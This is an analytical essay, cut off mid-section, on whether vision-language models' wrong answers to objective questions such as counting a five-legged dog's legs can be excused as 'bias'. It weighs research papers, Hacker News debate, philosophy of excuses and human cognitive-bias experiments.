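# Can a model's wrong answer to an objective question be excused as bias?

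## What it means to call an error a bias

AI models that answer questions about pictures sometimes describe the usual version of a thing when the picture shows an unusual one. In a common example from 2025, researchers and ordinary users showed leading models pictures of a dog with five legs, asked how many legs it had, and repeatedly got the answer four. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on a large set of altered pictures and attributed most of the failures to bias, meaning that what the models had learned about dogs in general swayed their count of the legs on the dog in the picture.

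When the paper appeared on the programmers' forum Hacker News in June 2025, some commenters defended the models. One called the mistakes "very human-like errors". Another wrote that plenty of people, asked about a picture of a dog, would say four without counting. A third replied that humans do have biases but still get questions this simple right. The same defence appeared in December 2025 in a thread titled *Gemini 3 Pro*, after a Google model of that name. Users reported that several models counted four legs on their five-legged dogs, and someone answered that "we all have trained biases".

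People in these exchanges use the word "bias" for several things. They also disagree, mostly without noticing, about whether calling a mistake bias is meant to explain where the wrong answer came from or to excuse the model for it.

### Models, priors and altered pictures

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some developers start with a language model trained only on text and add a component that converts images into a form it can process. Others train on text and images together. Either way, much of what the model learns about visible things comes from written sentences, such as that the US flag has 50 stars or that chickens have two legs. Vo, Dang and colleagues suspect that VLMs inherit strong biases from this text. When a VLM is asked how many legs a chicken in a picture has, the answer "two" could come from the picture or from what the model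 learned from text. If the chicken is ordinary, both sources give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

A prior is what a person or model expects before looking at the case in hand. Relying on one is usually sensible, and a little arithmetic shows when it stops being so. Suppose that one dog in a million has five legs. The odds against five are then about a million to one, and any piece of evidence multiplies the odds on five by a factor: how much likelier that evidence is if the dog has five legs than if it has four. A blurred glimpse of something like an extra leg might be a hundred times likelier with a five-legged dog. That still leaves odds of ten thousand to one against, and "four" remains the better answer. A sharp side view of five separate legs might be a billion times likelier, which turns the odds into a thousand to one in favour of five.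 A Hacker News commenter made the same point about a three-legged chicken: it matters whether the bird passed a bush in the distance or stood right in front of you. To answer "four" to the sharp side view is a prior override, which means giving the answer the prior supports when the image supports another. (No one needs to suppose that a VLM performs this sum. The sum only sets a standard for the answer.)

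Researchers separate the two sources with counterfactual images, which are pictures of familiar things altered so that the usual answer is wrong, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. Vo, Dang and colleagues had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They checked the results by hand and kept only pictures that clearly showed three legs on a bird or five on a mammal. They also asked plain questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" For the Nike logo, they asked about "stylized curves" instead of using the brand's word, "swoosh". Earlier tests had often built the misleading idea into the question, for example by asking whether the mouse was smaller than the cat when the picture showed a small cat and a larger mouse. A wrong answer to that could come from the wording as easily as from the prior.

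The bias rate in the same paper is the share of all answers to counterfactual images that match the familiar answer. Readers can easily mistake it for a share of the errors. If 70 of 100 answers about the four-striped logo were "three", 20 were "four" and 10 were other numbers, the bias rate would be 70%, but the familiar answer would make up 70 of the 80 errors, or 87.5%.

### Three senses of bias

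"Bias" sometimes means favoring some answers over others when all are acceptable. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models respond to the same question asked many times, defines a biased answer as one the model chooses more often than other equally valid answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, gave 7 in about 70% of its replies to a request for a random digit. As with throws of a loaded die, each 7 is a legitimate result, and the fault is in the pattern. One Hacker News commenter first defined bias as "a tendency to be wrong in an identifiable direction", but amended the definition after encountering the example of dice, because the fault need not be in any individual output.

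That commenter's original definition fits a different sense of bias, a systematic departure from a correct answer. Here the answers are all wrong, and wrong in the same direction. If a model looked at a hundred five-legged dogs and gave a mix of threes, fours, sixes and sevens, we would say it counts badly. A hundred fours would suggest that something is pulling its count toward four. The bias rate measures this pattern, and Vo, Dang and colleagues state explicitly that the answers it counts are incorrect for the altered image.

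Most people first encounter bias in the sense of prejudice about social groups. Luu's *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* describes an Asian graduate student at MIT who asked the image service Playground AI to turn her picture into a professional profile photo. The service returned a white face with blue eyes. A Hacker News discussion mixed this kind of bias with the miscounting of a dog's legs when someone who had co-written *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* complained that Vo, Dang and colleagues had not cited that earlier work. One commenter objected that social biases are subjective and facts are not. Another replied that there is little difference for the model, because both kinds of bias come from the training data. The common origin is plausible, but the two complaints are still different. A prejudiced output can be unfair to somebody, whereas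 the only objection to the miscount is that the number is false. An output can also be both unfair and false, as the student's photo was.

Philosophers have tried to find one idea behind the various uses of "bias." In *Bias* (2022), Thomas Kelly proposes that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. He distinguishes a pejorative sense, as when we call a referee biased, from an innocuous sense, as when we call a coin biased. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against positing the innocuous sense at all. The disagreement has some bearing on the model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog, because excusing the error as "only bias" relies on the innocuous sense, which carries no blame. But unlike a coin toss, the model's count departs from a correct answer.

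Bias can be defined neutrally as a systematic lean towards one answer. Whether the lean is also an error then depends on the kind of question. Another participant in the Hacker News thread used the word much more broadly, holding that presenting bias is all a model ever does and that even fair dice are biased, towards true randomness. This may be a useful way to think about how models work, but it doesn't excuse a wrong answer, because by this definition right answers are bias too.

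### Kinds of question

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues wrote four questions on each topic in a set. Their questions about digits show how much the wording matters.

| Wording | Kind of question | Acceptable answers | If a model gives the same digit every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit between 0 and 9 do you prefer? | Subjective | Any digit | It has a steady preference and makes no error |
| Generate a random digit between 0 and 9. | Random-choice | Any digit, each equally often | It is biased, though no single answer is wrong |
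| Which digit is the only even prime number? | Objective, easy | 2 | It is right every time if the digit is 2, and wrong every time otherwise |
| What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | Objective, hard | 0 | It is right every time if the digit is 0, and wrong every time otherwise |

A subjective question is about a preference or opinion and has several acceptable answers. A random-choice question calls for an arbitrary pick, and every option should come up equally often. An objective question has one correct answer that someone can check.

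Repeating an answer is not in itself a sign of a fault. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues put each question to a model thirty separate times. If a model asked for a random digit gives the same one every time, that is overwhelming evidence of bias, because a fair picker would do so only about once in 10<sup>29</sup> attempts. But a model that answers 2 every time when asked for the even prime is simply right. The researchers' definition of biased behaviour excludes consistently choosing the only correct answer.

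The kinds of question also differ in how much evidence it takes to find a fault. A single 7 in reply to the request for a random digit is no evidence of one. Playground AI's chief executive relied on this point when the Boston Globe asked about the student's photo, asking in return whether a single roll of 1 would prove a die biased. It would not, but the student had asked for a professional version of her own face, and a single result with somebody else's features fails that request. Showing that the failure is systematic takes repetition. Luu supplied some by running the same prompt, with "man" in place of "girl", on a profile photo of a Vietnamese face, and the service usually made the face white. Similarly, one answer of "four" is enough to establish an error about the five-legged dog, but establishing a bias takes many such answers.

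A question can be objective even when it is hard to answer. Few people can produce the 50th decimal of pi from memory, so we might forgive a wrong guess, but 0 is still the only right answer. The number of legs visible in a clear picture is just as objective and far easier to check.

### Explaining, justifying and excusing

Excusing a wrong guess is different from saying that the guess was acceptable. J. L. Austin (1961) drew this distinction for human conduct in *A Plea for Excuses*. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but accepts only part of the responsibility, or none. In Austin's example, a person who has dropped the tea-tray could say "An emotional storm was about to break out", which is a justification because dropping the tray was a sensible way to head off the storm. "There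 was a wasp" is an excuse. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that both defences clear a person of blame and that philosophers have found it hard to agree on exactly how they differ, but the rough division is enough here.

An explanation gives the cause of an event but leaves open whether the event was bad and how far anyone should answer for it. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, for instance, conjecture that a language model may lean toward an answer because it actually prefers it, because the question is too hard, or because its training data is imbalanced. Any of these could explain a given answer without making it more acceptable.

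People arguing about AI often treat an explanation of an error as a justification for it. Defenders of Playground AI pointed out that most professional stock photos show white people, and took this to mean that nothing had gone wrong. Luu replies with a less charged example. Suppose you ask a garage's chatbot to book a change to winter tyres, and the garage changes your oil because the chatbot turns every request into the most common kind of appointment. This explains the mistake, but the chatbot is still broken. Luu does allow for a different plea, that such a fault is much harder to fix in a machine-learning system than in ordinary software. In Austin's terms, that plea is closer to an excuse, because people who make it concede the fault and ask for some patience with it.

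"It is only bias" could be meant as an explanation, a justification or an excuse. As an explanation, it means that the answer came from the model's prior and not from the picture. Experiments can test that, and someone can accept it and still think the error inexcusable. As a justification, it means that "four" was an acceptable answer. That would be reasonable if the model had been asked for its favourite digit, but for a leg count it needs a further argument, either that the question had another reading or that the picture left real doubt.

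Someone who says "people are biased too" is most naturally heard as offering an excuse. They accept that "four" was wrong but want us to hold it less against the model. This may seem odd, since the model was perhaps never responsible for its answer. Austin helps a little here by pointing out that blame mixes disapproval of what happened with a judgment about how far somebody was responsible for it. We can judge the answer wrong without deciding whether a model can be responsible for anything. The excuse then becomes a claim about how much the wrong answer should lower our opinion of the model, and the answer is still wrong even if we accept that claim completely.

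Excuses also tend to remove only part of the blame. Austin remarks that the average excuse gets us only "out of the fire into the frying pan", and that many excuses, such as clumsiness, sound at first like accusations. Bias is one of these, because a person who pleads it admits to answering unreliably. How much an excuse helps depends on the standard for the act. Austin observes that we accept inadvertence as an excuse for treading on a snail but not for treading on a baby. We are also stricter about acts that follow rules, such as spelling, where we expect people to get it right. Counting the legs in a clear picture seems much more like spelling than like treading on a snail.

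Appealing to what other people would have done adds a factual condition that Austin does not discuss. A wasp is a good excuse for dropping a tray partly because most of us would have flinched too. If everyone else at the table would have held on, the wasp still explains why the tray fell, but it is a much weaker excuse.

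## The position that a question with one right answer leaves no room for bias

People who reject the excuse outright tend to do so in a sentence or two, as if the point were obvious. Set out in steps, their argument looks like this:

1. A lean towards one answer is tolerable only where it selects among acceptable answers.
2. An objective question has just one acceptable answer.
3. On an objective question, then, a lean either agrees with the right answer and makes no difference, or it produces a wrong one.
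4. A wrong answer to an objective question is an error, whatever caused it.
5. So "it is only bias" may explain why a model counts four legs on a clearly five-legged dog, but it gives nobody a reason to tolerate the answer.

People arguing online usually drop the "only" from the first step. They argue that bias is fine where several answers are acceptable, that this question has only one, and that bias is therefore not fine here. That doesn't follow, just as a sign allowing dogs in the garden doesn't settle whether they may come into the house. The conclusion needs the stronger claim that bias is tolerable only where other answers are acceptable. The serious objections dispute either that claim or the claim that a question as plain as a leg count has one acceptable answer.

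### The exchange on Hacker News

Most of the argument appears, in pieces, in the June 2025 Hacker News thread. A user called hkmaxpro wrote, "Social biases are subjective. Facts are not," referring to facts such as the number of legs on an animal or whether two lines are parallel. A user called vokhanhan25 agreed, distinguishing factual questions, which have "only one correct answer", from social ones, which have "multiple plausible answers". When another user suggested that the finding just reflected the world's bias unless somebody had deliberately skewed the training data, vokhanhan25 replied that models can be biased, but that this shouldn't be a reason to get the answer wrong.

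Vokhanhan25 is also the name of the LinkedIn page on the CV of An Vo, the paper's first author. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues had already built the distinction into their definition of bias before the thread. This doesn't affect the logic, but it makes the thread weaker evidence than it first appears that the distinction comes naturally to outsiders.

The line in Hkmaxpro's slogan is also slightly misplaced. Luu mentions a Google image classifier that labelled a black hand holding a thermometer as a hand and a gun, and a white hand holding one as a hand and a tool. The bias is social, but the label "gun" is wrong, and anyone can check that. Someone defended the classifier by asking about base rates, meaning how common guns are in each group. Luu replied that gun ownership in the United States is much higher among white people, and that very few of the objects people in either group hold are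 guns. The argument in the numbered steps covers this case because it depends on the type of question, not on where the bias came from.

Users in the thread also disagreed about what computers are for. One pointed out that plenty of people would say "four" about the dog without looking. Freeone3000 answered, "But we invented computers to be correct", and asked why a computer's mistake should become acceptable because people make it too. The first user found it interesting that models were doing something our brains also do. Someone else added that automation has only ever meant an object doing what a human can do. Freeone3000 still disagreed, writing, "It needs to be right to be useful!"

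I suspect — or rather, any reader of the exchange may suspect — that the two were not really disagreeing.

One was interested in how models work, the other in whether to rely on them. Freeone3000's first point, that the machine was "invented to be correct", is also weaker than the second, that an answer has to be right to be useful. Another participant, thomastjeffery, observed that every step of a conventional program is unambiguously defined, whereas a language model works by statistical association. If so, "invented to be correct" describes a spreadsheet better than a VLM. The second point depends only on what the person asking wanted, not on how anyone designed the machine.

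### Luu's comparison with ordinary software

Luu had noticed the same double standard earlier, in an essay drafted in 2023 and published in 2024. Luu asks why people who would call any other malfunction a bug so often deny that a biased output is one. Luu thinks no reasonable person would oppose fixing scheduling software without AI if it made the garage chatbot's mistake and booked oil changes for people who wanted their tyres changed.

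To see whether people defend other software similarly, Luu searched Reddit for complaints about autocorrect and read the top three threads. Two of the 255 comments, both by the same person, denied that a wrong correction was a bug. Luu estimates that in discussions of generative AI, it is not uncommon for half the commenters to deny that a wrong output is a bug. The comparison is small and informal, and it is confounded because the AI examples were about race and the autocorrect examples were not. The thread about five-legged dogs addresses this confounder a little. The number of legs on a dog is not a politically charged subject, and several commenters still defended the models, although few went as far as to call "four" correct.

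Some defenders of the service that whitened a student's profile photo argued that other image models have the opposite bias and produce many Asian women. Luu compares this to excusing the unwanted oil change because another company's software turns oil changes into tyre changes. Errors on objective questions don't cancel out either. If one model counts three stripes on a four-striped shoe and another counts five, both users get a wrong answer even though the average is correct.

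The argument holds models to a standard that we already apply to people, as Luu's best example here shows. Luu's legal first name is Dan, but at three of six employers somebody changed it to Daniel, presumably because Dan is usually short for Daniel and the entry looked like a mistake. This is a prior override on a question with one checkable answer. At one company the change affected only the name shown on emails, and Luu let it stand. At the other two it reached important paperwork, and Luu had to have it changed back so that tax and insurance records would match. The people responsible had an understandable reason to expect "Daniel", but that did not make it an acceptable entry.

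### Why a tool's errors may matter more

There is still reason to be stricter with a tool, because people often consult one when they can't or don't want to check the answer themselves. A Hacker News user, roywiggins, showed ChatGPT a sign that read "no smoking" in print and, as far as roywiggins could tell, "accessible" in braille. The model read the print and then made up a braille transcription. It did almost as badly when given an image cropped to the braille, so it may have been unable to read the dots. For someone who needs to know what the braille says, it makes no difference whether the cause was bias or inability.

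Errors that match expectations are also hard to catch. Another user, rafram, had found that when a VLM can't read a word in a scanned document, it outputs a likely word instead. Older text-recognition software tends to produce obvious garbage in such places. The VLM's guess is often the word a human reviewer expects, so the reviewer doesn't notice the error.

Then there is scale. Luu argues that software has always carried its makers' biases, and that wider automation spreads them further. A single clerk who assumes that every Dan is a Daniel spoils the records of one office, but a model with the same habit can spoil them everywhere at once. Nor does it help much to ask again. Suppose five people each have a 20% chance of miscounting some legs, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority of them gets it wrong is only about 6%. When Vo, Dang and colleagues repeated each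 of their picture experiments five times, the outcomes were nearly identical, and mean accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Switching suppliers would have achieved little more. Across five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the bias rate ranged only from about 74% to 77%. (The advantage of asking several people disappears if they all share the same bias, which is one reason it matters whether people make this mistake.)

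A tool can't deserve blame, so the complaint falon whoever made it. Yossi Kreinin, in a comment that Luu reproduces, describes AI bias as what happens when a company can't be bothered to fix a bug that neither the market nor the government compels it to fix. Laurence Tratt, quoted in the same essay, is more forgiving. Some web forms rejected Tratt's old address because the house had a name and no number, and Tratt doubts that a programmer living in a city could reasonably have foreseen this. That is a fair excuse for a company the first time, but a weaker one once customers have reported the problem.

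People tolerate a good deal of error in their tools. Luu concedes this about consumer software, where buyers overwhelmingly choose more features over better quality.

This does not imply agreement that the wrong answers are acceptable. Someone who keeps using a map application that underestimates rush-hour journeys has decided that the application is worth having, but its wrong estimates still make them late.

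### Leans among acceptable answers

If the first step of the argument is right, models should have many leans that bother nobody, and they do. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and repeated each request thirty times per model. They called a model biased on a request if at least twenty of its thirty answers agreed. Anthropic's Sonnet-5 was biased on 77.7% of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 54.5%.

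They then placed each request in thirty everyday scenarios, such as asking which well-known butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. On average across the four models, only about a quarter of the biases persisted. One small open model, a version of Olmo 3, picked 42 in 73% of its replies to a request for a random number, but in only 13% of the scenarios. Its preference for the monarch butterfly fell only from 100% to 93%.

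A model that always names the monarch when asked for a random butterfly has a trivial fault, but a monarch is a good choice for the birthday invitation. If the same test is applied to an objective question, an answer that stays the same across thirty rewordings could reflect either secure knowledge or an unshakeable wrong belief. Someone has to know the right answer to tell which, because a model can prefer a right or a wrong answer equally strongly.

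Consistently favouring some acceptable answers over others can still be unfair. The Hacker News user drdeca gave the example of a system that selects job applicants. It might never choose a worse candidate over a better one, yet favour one group whenever two candidates are equally qualified. No single choice would be wrong, but most of us would call the system unfair. Luu reports a similar pattern in pictures. Rob Ricci asked an image service for profile photos of professors in various subjects. Any one of the pictures could pass as a professor, but in the 28 images for the first seven subjects, perhaps one or two people were not white.

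An irrelevant number can pull people's judgments toward it, even in criminal sentencing. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and roll a pair of dice, loaded to total either three or nine, before proposing a sentence. Those who rolled nine proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled three. Either sentence might be defensible by itself, but the dice should not have influenced the choice.

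These cases refute the loose version of the argument, that bias is fine wherever several answers are acceptable. They don't refute the stricter version, that bias is fine only where several answers are acceptable, because it allows that some biases are wrong even there. Nor does condemning these biases commit us to condemning a bias towards false answers even more, since we condemn the hiring system for being unfair, and a miscount isn't unfair.

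### Leans towards wrong answers that make sense

The version with "only" has a different weakness. Some leans are sensible even though they produce wrong answers to objective questions. Whether a kitchen is on fire has one right answer, but manufacturers make smoke alarms that lean towards "yes". We accept some false alarms over burnt toast, though each is an error, because missing a fire would be so much worse.

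A user called kmeisthax defended the models. Real dogs almost never have five legs, and training pictures are sometimes misleading, for instance when one dog stands in front of another, so a model may make fewer mistakes by defaulting to four legs than by trying to count. On this view, the researchers created a problem that barely exists outside their test.

The arithmetic supports kmeisthax up to a point. If one in a million pictures of dogs shows a dog with five legs, a model that always answers "four" makes one mistake in a million, while a model that counts, and miscounts once in a thousand pictures, makes about a thousand. But people are much more likely to ask how many legs a dog has when something looks odd. If one in a hundred of the dogs they ask about has an extra leg, always answering "four" produces 10,000 mistakes in a million, while counting still produces about a thousand.

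A model also does not need to follow one policy for every picture. As in the earlier sum about odds, it can rely on its prior for a blurred glimpse and still go by a sharp side view. A smoke alarm's lean is excusable because its evidence is uncertain and one of its two possible errors is much worse than the other. Neither condition holds for a clear picture of a dog. The answer "four" is therefore still inexcusable when the first step is amended, as it should be, to tolerate a lean only where it selects among acceptable answers or where the evidence leaves enough doubt that leaning is the best policy.

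### Whether the question has one answer

One could also object that the question was not objective as asked. Many visual questions aren't. If a picture shows a red bus and a blue one, "What colour is the bus?" has two reasonable answers. In *Looking Beyond the One*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) conclude that such ambiguity is not just an artefact of how people label test data, and that models often represent it internally without showing it in their answers.

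On Hacker News, kevinmhickey suggested that "How many legs does this animal have?" has the same defect, because it could refer to the bird in the picture or to that kind of bird in general. A model that recognises a chicken and answers "two" has given the right answer about chickens, and kevinmhickey would expect a child to do the same. The test's format strengthens this objection, because Vo, Dang and colleagues told the models to answer with a number in curly brackets, which left no room for a reply such as "chickens have two legs, but this one has three".

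They also gave each model a second wording, "Count the legs of this animal", which is much harder to misunderstand because it makes little sense as a request about a species. If the models had taken the first wording to be about the species and the second to be about the picture, they should have got about half the answers right. Their accuracy on animals across both wordings was 2.12%. Explicit instructions to rely only on details in the image improved results only marginally.

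The same researchers also tested models on pictures of no familiar kind. They drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, changed one cell, and asked what that cell contained. No general fact about grids could have supplied a different answer, but the models were right only 22.44% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. In one user's experiment, GPT-4o also evidently took the question to be about the picture. Shown a five-legged zebra, it replied that five legs appeared to be visible but that this was an illusion, because zebras have only four.

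People's answers are a further check on the wording, because people should disagree about an ambiguous question. In the same study, people who saw each picture for two seconds counted the animals' legs almost perfectly, though they did worse on some other timed tasks. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, by Luo, Cao and colleagues, paired each question with three images, one matching what text alone would suggest and two that a model could get right only by looking. People again answered almost perfectly, so they seem to understand the questions in both studies.

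The yes/no questions less clearly have one right answer. The official answer to "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" is "no" when the picture shows a five-legged puma, but the user LeoPanthera pointed out that a model might identify a puma and answer "yes" because pumas have four legs. One could also quibble that a puma with five legs does have four, just as somebody with five euros can truthfully say they have four. "Is this the Adidas logo?" is also ambiguous, since a logo with an extra stripe could reasonably pass for a bad copy of the Adidas logo or for something else. Nguyen (2025), one of the researchers, contrasted their neutral counting questions with yes/no prompts like these, which might set a model up to fail.

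The models scored 25.11% on the yes/no questions about altered pictures and did even worse on the counting questions, at 17.05%. A reader who distrusts the yes/no questions can therefore disregard them without weakening the argument much.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The official answer, or label, for a clear question can be wrong, so a model that disagrees with it is sometimes right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people check them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

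With altered pictures, an error in the answer key could make a model appear biased when it isn't. Vo, Dang and colleagues report that when they asked an image generator for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. If they had used such a picture in the test with "five" as the official answer, a model that counted carefully and answered "four" would have seemed not to have looked at the picture. They guarded against this by checking every generated picture by hand.

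The researchers produced the flags, chessboards, game boards and grids with code rather than an image generator, so they knew exactly what each picture contained. The models did badly on these too, with an average accuracy of 9.25% on flags and 2.26% on game boards. An error rate of a few per cent in the answer key could not account for failures on this scale. For labelling errors to explain the models' results on animals, nearly every picture in the set would have to be mislabelled.

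### Which questions the argument covers

The argument therefore applies only to some questions about facts. People must agree on what the question means, the available evidence must settle it, and somebody must have checked the official answer.

| Question | Acceptable answer | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of this animal (sharp picture, five legs) | Five | Yes |
| How many legs does this animal have? (same picture) | Five, unless the question is about the species | Yes, if the setting makes clear that it is about the picture |
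| Is this an animal with 4 legs? (same picture) | "No" is the natural answer, but "yes" is arguable | Not safely |
| How many legs does this animal have? (blurred, distant view) | The actual number | A wrong answer is an error, but leaning on the prior may be the best policy |
| Which butterfly should go on this invitation? | Any suitable butterfly | No |

A question about how many legs, stripes or stars appear in a clear picture has one right answer, so bias can't make a wrong count acceptable. A defender of the models can agree and still argue that the error deserves some leniency if people looking at the same picture would be likely to make it too.

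## The position that models err as people do, by relying on what they expect

Someone can accept that a model is wrong to count four legs on a five-legged dog and still think it made an ordinary mistake. When the evidence is weak, any learner does better by combining it with what it already expects, and people do this all the time. On this view, the model relied too much on its expectations, as people also do, so we should judge it about as harshly as we would judge them.

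A user called jbay808 argued in the Hacker News thread on the paper by Vo and colleagues that VLMs do see the images, but give too much weight to prior knowledge or too little to the chance of a trick question. Jbay808 reasoned that a model that saw nothing and only repeated what it had memorised could hardly have got 17% of the answers right. People who are asked to count a lion's legs suspect a trick, so they count. But jbay808 doubted that most people would notice anything odd about the same lion in an advertisement on the side of a passing bus.

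Another defender, jxjnskkzxxhx, conceded that people and models might differ in how often they answer without counting, but said that "they both do it". This concession weakens the defense, because a mistake that people rarely make does little to excuse a model that makes it nearly every time.

The defence makes one claim about good reasoning and one about people. Arithmetic can settle whether a prior should outweigh a picture, and psychologists have run many experiments on whether people let their expectations mislead them.

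### Human errors on questions with right answers

Many of the classic experiments on human bias used questions that have a right answer, because a psychologist needs to know the right answer to show that people err. This counts against a common reply to the defence, which is that human bias belongs to matters of taste and judgment, where several answers are acceptable.

The most famous example is about a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

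Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to see this. They changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They offered a hypothetical $10 bet in place of a question about probability, and 56% bet on the wrong option. They wrote out the correct argument beside an incorrect one, and 65% found the incorrect one more convincing. Doctors did no better with a similar question about which symptoms a patient was likely to have. On average, 91% of their rankings rated a pair of symptoms as more likely than one of the symptoms in that pair.

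Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well Linda fits their image of a feminist or a bank teller, and report this as a probability. In a sense, people are relying on what they expect, since the image comes from what they already believe about feminists and bank tellers. But Tversky and Kahneman had earlier shown that people can also err by ignoring what they should expect.

In the earlier study, *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told one group that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. However strong the evidence in a description, the odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times as high in the group told there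 were more engineers (70/30 divided by 30/70). If the group told there were 30 engineers put the chance at 50%, the other group should have put it at about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

One description was of Dick, a man who was able, motivated and well liked. It contained nothing relevant to his profession, so the right answers were 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer in both was 50%. When people had no description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%, so even a worthless description was enough to make them ignore the prior.

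A model that answers "four" to a clear picture of the dog keeps its prior despite good evidence. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects made the opposite error, setting aside a good prior because of bad evidence. Psychologists call their error base-rate neglect, and it shows that people weigh priors badly, but not that they rely on them too much. The literature on human bias, if cited as a whole in the models' defence, therefore includes some evidence against that defence.

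### Wrong answers that survive a warning

The bat-and-ball problem is a better parallel for a model that persists in a wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people say ten cents. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the price of the bat $1.05. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.00, which is only ninety cents more.

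In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) gave this problem and two similar ones to 3,428 people, most of them students. A third got none right, and only 17% got all three. Even at MIT, fewer than half got all three. People who answered "ten cents" thought the problem was easy, estimating on average that 92% of others would solve it. Those who had solved it estimated 62%, which was still much too high. People did far better when told that a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana cost 13 cents more than the bagel, probably because those numbers don't suggest an easy answer.

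The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) reports Frederick's later work on the problem with Andrew Meyer. Only 13% of people solved it without a warning, and 23% did when warned that many people miss it. Telling people that ten cents was wrong raised the share who solved it by 17 to 23 percentage points compared with groups not given the hint, but many still failed. When asked to consider the correct answer, 31% gave it, and 77% did when simply told to enter that answer.

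These results suggest that people don't reliably get easy questions right, even when they know to be careful. Checking "ten cents" takes one addition and one subtraction, and nearly everyone can do both. Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check only approximately and accept an answer if it is nearly right. To support this, they found that as the price difference shrank and the intuitive answer became further off, people slowed down and the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 57%.

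The cause differs somewhat from that of the dog error, though. People get "ten cents" from the numbers in the puzzle, not from experience of what balls cost. The puzzle also involves a relation between two prices, which people replace with an easier sum, while counting legs involves no such step.

### Habits, illusions and things nobody was looking for

Another Hacker News user, bumby, suggested the Stroop task as a parallel that involves a learned habit. In this task, people see the names of colours printed in a different colour, such as the word "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. Bumby said that people under time pressure often get this wrong.

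In the original experiment from the 1930s, a hundred students took about 63 seconds on average to name the colours of a hundred plain squares. When conflicting words replaced the squares, they took about 110 seconds, or 74% longer, because reading is so well practised that it interferes with naming the colours. But the students were told to correct their mistakes, and they left mistakes uncorrected in fewer than one answer in a hundred. The habit of reading slowed them much more than it reduced their accuracy. If VLMs behaved like this, they would take longer to count the legs of a five-legged dog but would still answer "five".

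Visual illusions seem more promising for the defence because they distort what people see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads, and the line whose arrowheads point inwards looks longer. Measuring the lines with a ruler shows that they are equal, so this question also has one right answer.

One influential account attributes the illusion to a learned expectation. People who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to treat such arrowheads as the corners of rooms and boxes, so they see one line as further away and therefore longer. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures and reported that some groups hardly experienced the illusion. If this account is right, the illusion is much like a VLM's bias, because in both cases patterns in past experience distort the response to a new image.

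Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the account is almost certainly false. They cite an experiment in which guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish then saw the Müller-Lyer figure, they went to the line that looks longer to us. People born blind also experience the illusion once they gain their sight. Amir and Firestone conclude that the illusion comes from innate and very old features of visual processing. If they are right, it is a poor parallel for something a model picks up from its training data.

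The illusion does show that what a person says about a thing can differ from how it looks to them. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them, but you can say that they are equal. Someone who has a ruler and still answers "unequal" can't blame the illusion. We don't yet know whether a VLM has a similar gap between what it sees and what it answers.

The unnoticed gorilla came up in the thread as well. A user called DeathRay2K had claimed that everyone alive would count a dog's legs carefully if asked, and ekianjo replied by asking whether DeathRay2K had never seen the gorilla video. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, describes this 1999 study by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. They asked people to watch players passing basketballs and count the passes. Partway through, somebody in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for five seconds.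 In other versions, a woman with an umbrella did so instead. Of the 96 people who saw a version with the gorilla, 56% failed to report it. Even when the gorilla stopped in the middle and thumped its chest, six of twelve new viewers missed it. (More recent work that Young reports suggests that people retain some awareness of objects they say they never saw.)

But these viewers were busy counting something else, and more of them missed the unexpected figure when the experimenters made the counting harder. They were like jbay808's pedestrian, who sees a five-legged lion go by on a bus while thinking about other things. The people who counted legs almost perfectly for Vo, Dang and colleagues, however, had been told to count them. The gorilla experiment therefore shows very little about how people answer a direct question about what they see, though it shows a good deal about what they miss when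 nobody has asked.

### The dispute over whether people were wrong

Some psychologists think that many of these human answers were not errors. If they are right, people are less biased than they would have to be for the defence to work. A defender might also hope to excuse models' answers in the same way, since an answer that looks wrong by one standard may be sensible by another.

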